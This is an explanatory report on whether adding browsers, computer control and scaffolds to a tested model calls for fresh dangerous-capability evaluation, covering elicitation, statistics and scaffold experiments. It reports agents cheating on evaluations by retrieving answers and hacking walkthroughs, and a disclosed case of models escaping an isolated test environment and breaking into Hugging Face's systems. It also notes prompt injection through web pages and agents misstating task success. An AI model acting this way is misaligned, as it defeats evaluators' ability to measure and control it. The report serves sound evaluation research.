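# Whether Added Tools and Scaffolding Require New Dangerous-Capability Testing

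## What is tested, and what changes when a product adds tools

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Developers of the most advanced models run these evaluations before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. After release, the developer may connect the same model to a web browser, let it run programs or give it control of a computer, and sell the result as a new product. That product can do things that nobody tested, even if the model itself has not changed. Developers disagree on whether such an addition makes the earlier test out of date.

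### Models, tools, scaffolds and products

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and can act only by producing text. If a user asks it to delete a file, the model can write the command, but the file remains until other software runs that command. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, being able to describe an action in text does not give a model the ability to perform it.

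A tool is something outside the model that it can use, such as a web browser, a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes) or control of a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Separate software, called the scaffold, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input and prompts the model for the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this loop is what makes a system an agent, because it allows the system to try a strategy, register the outcome and try something else. A scaffold may also store notes between sessions or divide a job among several copies of the model. Some writers distinguish the scaffold from the "harness", while the AI developer Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

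A product combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this combination an AI system and keeps the word "model" for the engine inside it. A chat assistant and a browsing agent can therefore share one model. The distinction is less clear in regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act, counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model.

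Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. The guide calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. Evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies between runs. They then grade the outcome, meaning the state of the test environment at the end, because the agent's own account may be wrong. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

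How to read the score depends on who is using the agent. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which is poor for a paying customer. It will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can start again after each failure.

### How a safety framework uses the results

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what safeguards the results require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

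Most of them work in a similar way. The developer describes a route to severe harm, such as a model giving a person with basic scientific training enough help to make a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model's help along that route would call for stronger safeguards. Evaluations estimate how close the model is to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against theft and add measures against misuse, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment when safeguards fall short. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this overall process as an "if-then" structure with two decisions. The developer first decides whether the model has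 an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, then whether the model is acceptable to deploy once those safeguards are in place.

Evaluators cannot directly measure how close a model is to a threshold, because that would mean having it help build a real weapon. Instead, they compare its answers to biology questions with those of experts, or test how much access to the model helps novices. A low score on these indirect tests may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to bring out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation, by using good prompts, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), tools and scaffolds. METR warns that an evaluation without a dedicated elicitation effort may significantly underestimate a model, because these same techniques can improve its performance later. Techniques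 like these are called post-training enhancements when they are applied after the initial training. A developer can allow for them, and for error, by keeping a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold.

Developers publish the results of safety testing in a system card, released with the model or product. A shorter supplement to an earlier card is called an addendum. Developers who follow the European code must also give the EU's AI Office a fuller report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

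### An invented example: tested in April, sold again in October

Suppose a developer finishes a model in April. Its testers give the model a terminal, a window for typing commands, on a closed network with no browser or internet access. They set it forty hacking tasks, and it completes twelve. The developer had decided beforehand that completing twenty-four would be a sign that the model was near the threshold for cyberattacks. The developer reports in the system card that the model is below the threshold and releases it as a chat assistant. The assistant refuses plainly harmful requests, and a filter scans the text of each conversation.

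In October the developer launches an agent built on the same weights. The agent browses the web and operates a computer by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Users can leave it logged in to their email. A real developer might also fine-tune the model for such a product, but here only the tools and the scaffold are new. They may have changed what the model can accomplish, what it can access, and how well its safeguards work.

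#### Capability: what the model can accomplish

Some of the twenty-eight tasks the model failed in April may have involved an unfamiliar program whose manual it can now look up with a browser. If there were nine such tasks and the agent now completes them all, its score rises from twelve to twenty-one, just short of the warning level. If the failures came from weak reasoning about code, the browser may add almost nothing. The April result does not show which explanation is right. A new tool also does not guarantee any gain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that assembling a scaffold around a model is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent.

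Finding out whether new tools make a model more dangerous requires rerunning the dangerous tasks with the tools attached and the safeguards removed. Otherwise, a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) calls this a pre-mitigation evaluation and describes it as an estimate of the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. Developers often train helpfulness and refusal together, in which case they must build a version without refusals for the test. The product's own scaffold may also be too weak for the test, because a capable attacker could write a better one. The European code therefore expects elicitation to match the relevant attackers as well as the expected use.

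How to describe the April test depends on what counts as a model's capability, and sources disagree about this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best elicitation and sufficient resources. On that definition, the nine extra tasks were already within the model's capability in April, and the test missed them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that tools may supply functions a model cannot perform internally, so the thing to assess is often the complete deployed system, including its memory, credentials and environment. On that view, twelve was a correct result for the April system, and the October system is a different one. Under the first definition, a better test in April might have been enough.

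#### Access: what the model can reach and affect

Now suppose the repeat test comes out at twelve again. The agent still has access to people's email accounts. In April, the model could already write a convincing fraudulent message, but a person had to send it. In October, the agent can send it, even though the scores on the hacking tasks are unchanged.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes affordances, which are what is available to a system in its environment, from permissions, which determine what the system may do there. An agent might be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. Access to cloud account creation is more serious, because it could let a system allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The *Playbook* is about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but the distinction applies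 equally to an agent that a criminal directs.

Assessing access is more like a security review than an exam. The developer lists each channel through which the agent can affect something, considers every action the channel makes possible, including harmful ones, and then removes any access the product does not need. Read-only access to a database, for example, rules out direct changes to the data however capable the model is. Testers can then check in a replica of the product that the limits hold. The setting matters too. The *Playbook* contrasts a military system that transliterates archive documents with one that takes part in targeting. This assessment does not produce a number to compare with the twenty-four in the developer's plan, so a framework that relies only on capability thresholds could miss a large change in access.

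#### Safeguards: whether the existing protections still work

The April safeguards were the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and a filter on conversation text. Neither was designed for the material the model now handles. A filter that scans typed messages does not cover screenshots. A harmful task may reach the model as a long series of clicks, each harmless on its own. Web pages also contain text written by strangers, which may include prompt injections, instructions planted so that the model will follow them as though they came from the user. Scaffolds can include defences, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a scanner that checks tools for malicious instructions and misses some of these attacks.

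A model's refusals in chat may not carry over to an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers show how such an agent will behave. The paper considers this assumption unsubstantiated because an agent can differ from the bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, but it acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that whether behavior carried over depended on the scaffold and the model. That experiment tested milder properties such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it bears only indirectly on refusals to help with weapons.

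A test of safeguards leaves them switched on while people attack them through every route the product has opened, such as hostile web pages, instructions hidden in images, and forbidden tasks split into small steps. Bowen and colleagues call this a post-mitigation evaluation. Its result is a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause, because someone may later find an attack the testers did not think of.

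The importance of this test depends on why the developer released the model in April. In the example, the model was below the capability threshold, and Bowen and colleagues accept that even weak refusals may be tolerable for such a model. The safeguards become critical only if the new tools raise the capability score. If the model had completed thirty tasks in April, the developer would have had to justify the release by the refusals and the filter. A few more completed tasks in October would then change little, unless the model reached some higher threshold, but a filter that no longer worked would undo the whole case for release.

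### Three answers

The developer could assess every such product afresh. Before the October launch, it would repeat the capability tests with the browser and computer control attached, review what the agent can reach, attack the safeguards and publish the results. This treats each combination of model, tools and scaffold as new. Gringras similarly concludes, for the properties in that experiment, that safety needs testing in each specific configuration.

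The developer could instead rely on the model's earlier assessment and, for the October launch, refer back to the April system card, perhaps with an addendum on new safeguards. The justification would be that the original evaluation already allowed for such tools, through strong elicitation or a wide safety margin. In the example, the gap between twelve and twenty-four would have to be larger than anything a browser and computer control could add. This argument covers only capability, so the developer would need separate reasons to think that the new access was acceptable and that the safeguards still held.

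Or the developer could reassess the model only when a trigger is met. A trigger is an event, a measurement or a date, fixed in advance, that requires a new assessment. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain some commitment on when or how often evaluations take place, and their triggers differ considerably. A rule that calls for new tests every six months would require testing the October agent whatever tools it had, while a rule based on a large rise in automated test scores might not. The European code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require an updated report, provided the change is material. The developer would have to judge whether adding a browser and control of a computer is a material change.

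## How the gain from a tool or scaffold is measured

To measure how much a tool adds, evaluators run the same model on the same tasks with and without it and compare the results. This paired comparison keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the result. In the invented example, the April model completed twelve of forty hacking tasks, and the October agent, built on the same weights, might complete twenty-one. The browser may explain the nine extra tasks, but so may a larger budget, answers found on the web, or luck.

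### Keeping the two runs equal

Evaluators usually stop an agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) by about 25%. An evaluator who raised the limit only when the agent had a browser could mistake that improvement for an effect of the browser.

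Equal token limits can also be unfair, because a browser fills the model's input with web pages and the agent may run out of tokens on a task it could have finished. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. Comparing the curves with and without the tool shows whether the gain depends on the budget and whether both budgets were too small. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about twenty hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a lower limit would show no gain even from a tool that made the whole attack possible.

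The number of attempts must also be the same with and without the tool. If evaluators allowed three tries with a browser and one without, a model with a 30% chance of success on each try would appear to gain 36 percentage points even if the browser had no effect.

Time limits cause subtler errors. In its guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, METR (2024) describes runs in which an agent waits so long for the model to respond that the thing it was working on expires. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots takes many small steps, so such delays could hurt it more than a version that types commands.

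### Getting the best from each version

An agent can fail with a new tool for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as formatting its requests wrongly or fetching web pages through the command line when it has a browser. METR calls such failures spurious if a small fix would remove them on almost any task, and tells evaluators to fix them and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, METR treats the failure as real. Evaluators may try to overcome it on practice tasks, but they must count it as a failure in the final test.

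Some failures are harder to classify. For example, a browsing tool may misread certain websites, and a fix for one site may not help with others. METR lets evaluators either fix these failures during the test or make a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice tasks and then accept any that remain. It based these rules on its own experience and described them as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

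In a paired comparison, evaluators need to do this work on both versions. If they spend a month improving the October agent but reuse the April prompts for the version without tools, the difference includes the effect of that work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to establish a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and report techniques that did not help. The protocol treats its advice on the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms.

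Evaluators also need separate tasks for practice and for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the agent to the particular tasks in the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. The network wrote this mainly for simpler tests than agent evaluations, but says that many of the same practices apply. On a set of forty hacking tasks, these percentages would leave only eight to twelve for the final score.

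### How much of the gain could be luck

Forty tasks are a small sample of all the hacking tasks a model might face, so the measured success rate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The interval runs from about 18% to 45% for twelve successes in forty tasks, and from about 37% to 67% for twenty-one. If a strict split left three successes in ten tasks, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%.

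The browser may have made a difference even though the intervals for twelve and twenty-one overlap. The evaluators know which tasks changed, so they can estimate the gain from those changes. If the agent completed nine new tasks and lost none, the estimated gain is 22.5 percentage points, with an approximate interval of 10 to 35. If the browser had no effect and each changed task could equally have gone either way, all nine would change in the same direction only about once in 256 experiments.

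A smaller gain is much harder to establish, especially if the tool also causes some failures, as this table of invented results shows.

| Number of tasks | Successes without the tool | Successes with the tool | Tasks gained and lost | Estimated gain, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 12 | 21 | 9 gained, 0 lost | 22.5 | 10 to 35 |
| 40 | 12 | 16 | 6 gained, 2 lost | 10 | −4 to 24 |
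| 400 | 120 | 160 | 60 gained, 20 lost | 10 | 6 to 14 |

With forty tasks, a true gain of 10 points is hard to distinguish from no gain. Using ten times as many tasks cuts the width of the confidence interval to about a third. The International Network advises evaluators to work out beforehand how many tasks they need to detect the effect they are looking for, and to run each task several times. Repeated runs average out the variation between attempts, but they do not make the forty tasks more representative.

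The interval matters for the decision as well as the size of the gain. The developer had set its warning level at twenty-four tasks, or 60%. A score of twenty-one falls below that level, but its interval reaches 67%, so the evaluators cannot rule out a true success rate above 60%.

Measuring the gain may require harder tasks as well as more tasks. AISI estimated its uncertainty about models' hacking ability by recalculating the result 1,000 times from random redraws of tasks and runs. For two recent models, the upper bounds were far above the estimates because the models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the set. If a model can already do almost everything in a test without a tool, the test cannot show what the tool adds.

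### When the browser finds the test

Many benchmarks are online with their answers, so an agent with a browser can look the answers up. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked how often three search agents from Perplexity did this. For about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case an agent replaced its own answer with the posted one. When the researchers blocked the site and asked the affected questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

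Over the whole test, that drop is at most half a percentage point. Searching the web roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, so copying from this one site explains little of the gain. But the agents may have found answers on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores fell on two of the three benchmarks.

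In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one agent with and without web search on 149 medical questions from the same exam. It answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it. They detected that the agent had retrieved the actual answer for only three questions. Their detector misses some leaks, but on these numbers, retrieved answers don't explain most of the improvement. Leaks are more common on older tests. On MedMCQA, a medical benchmark that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent found the posted answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

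Hacking tests have the same weakness. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the evaluation records of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found that agents had looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges. The agents used coding tools to do this, so removing the browser does not prevent it if the terminal can reach the internet. On one set of challenges, at least 0.3% of the recorded runs succeeded because of such cheating.

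Even a closed network may not prevent cheating. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

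The International Network recommends turning off internet access when a test does not need it, but testing a browser requires it. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of pages to search and keeping the test questions private. Evaluators can also read the transcripts to see what an agent found. The October agent may have found a program's manual, as a real attacker could, but if it found the solution to the exercise, its success is no evidence of how it would do against a real target.

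Contamination can also make a paired comparison understate the gain from a browser, because the model may have memorised the answers in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know instead of actually researching the web* reports that models without tools answered up to 44.5% of questions from memory on BrowseComp, a benchmark for browsing agents. Every model scored below 2% on a newer set of questions.

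### Compute-equivalent gain

A paired comparison gives a result in the units of one benchmark. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. More training compute tends to produce better models, so they asked how much more a developer would need to match the improvement from a tool. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

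1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, but with the enhancement added.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If a model without a browser would need five times the training compute to score as well as the model with one, the gain is 5. The definition assumes developers use training compute as efficiently as possible, so *C* and *C′* are the smallest amounts that reach each score.

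#### The calculation for Toolformer

Toolformer was a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Its developers had fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such tools. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3:

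*C′/C* > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so matching Toolformer would take more training compute than GPT-3 used. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the compute used in its original training.

The gain depended heavily on the task. On question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute, which gives a gain above 7. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool. Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different model families, so differences in design or training data may account for part of the factor of twenty.

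#### Findings across five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for five kinds of post-training enhancement. Most improved benchmark performance more than five times the training compute would have, and some more than twenty times the compute would have. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The table gives one example of each kind.

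| Kind of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
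| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Some of these figures measure something other than the effect of adding a tool. For WebGPT, OpenAI researchers connected GPT-3 to a web browser and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 13 because using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters. That figure reflects better training in using a browser, not the difference between having a browser and having none.

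GPT-3.5 running in the LATS agent scaffold scored higher than the larger GPT-4 given a few worked examples, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. But LATS used about eighty times as much compute to answer each question, so part of its gain may come from that extra compute.

#### Limits of the measure

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results that other researchers had chosen to publish, often for benchmarks on which the new technique did well. Training for some of the comparison models also used compute inefficiently, which exaggerates the gain. They found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it using data from newer models. They had little confidence in any single estimate but considered the estimates together informative about the typical size of the effect.

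A very high figure may mean only that extra training barely helps on that benchmark, in which case *C′* becomes enormous even if the tool adds only a few points. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques in mathematics by fitting a simple trend to a handful of models. They considered some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high.

They could not establish the total gain when developers combine enhancements. Multiplying the separate gains would quickly produce very large numbers, and they suspected diminishing returns for techniques that help with the same task. The October agent combines a browser, computer control and a scaffold, so nobody could predict its total gain by combining the published figures for each.

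The definition also fails when a task requires an action such as clicking a button or running a program. A language model without tools cannot take such actions, however much compute goes into its training, so *C′* does not exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agents, including one that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to laboratory equipment. They suggested comparing one scaffold with another for this kind of agent.

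#### Later uses

Most later work with the measure has studied training methods rather than tools. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes the direct experiments that the 2023 paper lacked. The guest researchers, who also reported this work in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without several improvements to the training method, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same result. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses three science and mathematics benchmarks to estimate a gain on the order of 10 for early models that reason at length before answering.

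A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. The Toolformer figure, for example, may not apply to current models, which are far larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore gives the measure a separate value at each scale of compute. Davidson and colleagues had noted that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, but they did not extrapolate their results.

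Forecasters have used the idea to estimate how quickly existing models improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a further threefold efficiency gain each year. It also cautions that the record is short, since nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 survey date from 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still lists how quickly post-training is improving as a big open problem.

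### Average scores and bottlenecks

Both methods usually summarise a tool's effect as a change in an average score. But severe harm often requires a series of steps, and one failed step can stop the whole attempt. CSIS argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The same increase in the average score can therefore be dangerous or not, depending on whether the tool weakens such a constraint.

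Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three and a 5% chance of completing the last. If the stages are independent and the attacker has one try, the whole attack succeeds about 3.6% of the time. One tool raises the first three stages to 100%. Another raises only the last, from 5% to 35%. Each tool adds 7.5 points to the average success rate across the four stages, but the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time with the first tool and about 26% of the time with the second.

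AI may also improve performance at one stage of a task without improving the final result. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI did not significantly affect whether they completed the stages of the practical work. A test of written protocols alone could have suggested a much larger change in risk than the laboratory trial did.

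For cyberattacks, evaluators can test more of the steps directly. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network and a seven-step one on an industrial control system. Running an agent through such a simulation with and without a tool would show where in the attack it gets stuck each time, which unrelated hacking puzzles cannot reveal.

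What limits an attacker varies because, as AISI points out, malicious actors differ in their technical skill and in the computing resources they can afford. A skilled group may already have connected the April model to a browser through its own scaffold, in which case the October product adds little. A novice who could not build that scaffold gets it ready-made. To measure what the product changes, evaluators therefore need to compare it with the model in a good home-made scaffold for the skilled group, and with the plain chat assistant for the novice.

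Focusing on a bottleneck makes the statistical problem worse, because only a few tasks in a general test may involve it. If three of the forty hacking tasks require the critical skill and the April model fails all three, its true success rate on such tasks could still be 50%. A model with that rate would fail all three one time in eight. The evaluators would need to write many more tasks requiring that skill before they could tell whether the browser had removed the bottleneck.

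## What experiments with and without scaffolding have found

Experiments on scaffolding have produced very different results. In one from 2026, changing the scaffold altered about as many results as repeating the test. In one from 2024, better tools raised a model's score from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers compared. Replacing one working scaffold with another often has little effect, but giving tools to a model that had none, or allowing it many more attempts, can change results a great deal. Most of the experiments used software engineering or general research tasks, so they are indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities, though a few measured hacking ability.

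### Replacing one working scaffold with another

METR mostly tests models in two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an adviser before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one its raters score highest. Some people suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do in commercial coding agents, which companies have put far more work into. To check, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, each company's own coding agent, and compared their time horizons with earlier results from ReAct and Triframe. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

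Neither commercial agent, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case the limit had held it back, and the result barely changed. Companies build these agents mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks ran with no human present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. All four scaffolds already let the model carry out software tasks, so the experiment shows the effect of changing a scaffold, not of adding one.

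Some apparent scaffold effects may be just normal variation between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using repeat runs as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

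Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks when Claude Code's file-editing tools were removed, and again when its command line was removed. The model could presumably do the same work with the remaining tools. However, 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since a test of that size would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did stand out. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The Qwen deficit probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit seemed to help, but the improvement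 was not statistically significant.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI research tasks. Across three scaffolds, each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035, while its average score differed by up to 0.055. The scaffold therefore mainly affected how consistently a model performed.

### Experiments that found larger differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault; if those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only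 6 points across scaffolds.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap of any model. The simple loop had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than the division of work. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning turned off, which may have left more for an external planner to contribute.

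Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in several scaffolds. Most scaffolds built for a particular benchmark scored higher than the leaderboard's general-purpose one. In some cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. A specialised scaffold raised nearly every model's score on one benchmark, but another raised some models' scores and lowered others' on GAIA, the benchmark Starace used. These results depend on which general-purpose scaffold served as the baseline, and the specialised scaffolds may not work as well outside the benchmarks they were built for.

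An even larger difference depended on how well the researchers had connected each scaffold to the test. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark on which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A developer who compared a product with the minimal version would record a gain of over 50 points, most of it from fixing the connection.

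### What extra work on a scaffold adds

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the strongest available model in a basic ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. On SWE-bench, the gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had begun to narrow by the institute's latest tests. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers had yet to catch up with the newest models.

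Results from 2026 suggest that an easy benchmark does not fully explain why scores are similar across scaffolds. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold gave it a clear advantage even though it had room to improve. But this result may not hold for work other than software repair, which developers have trained models intensively to do.

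The institute also ran an experiment on hacking tasks. Its staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for a leading model by changing the prompts, the command-line tool and the way the agent organised longer jobs. The model's success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher with the improved scaffold than with the institute's previous best one. In the invented example of the April model, that would be about four more tasks out of forty.

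The best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate. A scaffold can therefore make an attack much cheaper even if it adds little to what a model can do with an unlimited budget. The UK AI Security Institute does not build a special scaffold for every test, and warns that its published results may understate what models can do.

### Gains from a small compute budget

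An attacker can also improve an agent after its release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much someone could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on a single high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model whose weights anyone can download, and started with a 58% success rate on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high school students.

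Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of change: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts the model rewrote after each failure, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and a redesigned workflow. They allowed no help from people or stronger models. Within the budget, the best result was more than 40% above the starting rate, which would put it above 80%. Rewriting the prompts worked best. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs also improved results on exercises the model had not trained on.

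The 58% baseline is for one attempt, whereas the largest gains came from settings that allowed several. The result therefore applies to targets that an attacker can try repeatedly. If one failure ends the attack, only improvements made beforehand can help, and those used up more of the budget. The exercises were few and easy, and the model is now old, so the percentage may not hold for current models or serious attacks. None of the five changes gave the agent a new kind of tool, though Wei and colleagues note that a real attacker could also add a web browser.

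### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave copies of a Qwen model 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, including mathematical proofs, engineering problems and one exercise in exploiting a browser vulnerability. An automatic scorer graded every submission, and only the best one counted. They compared 100 agents working separately with ten teams of ten whose members shared notes on a forum.

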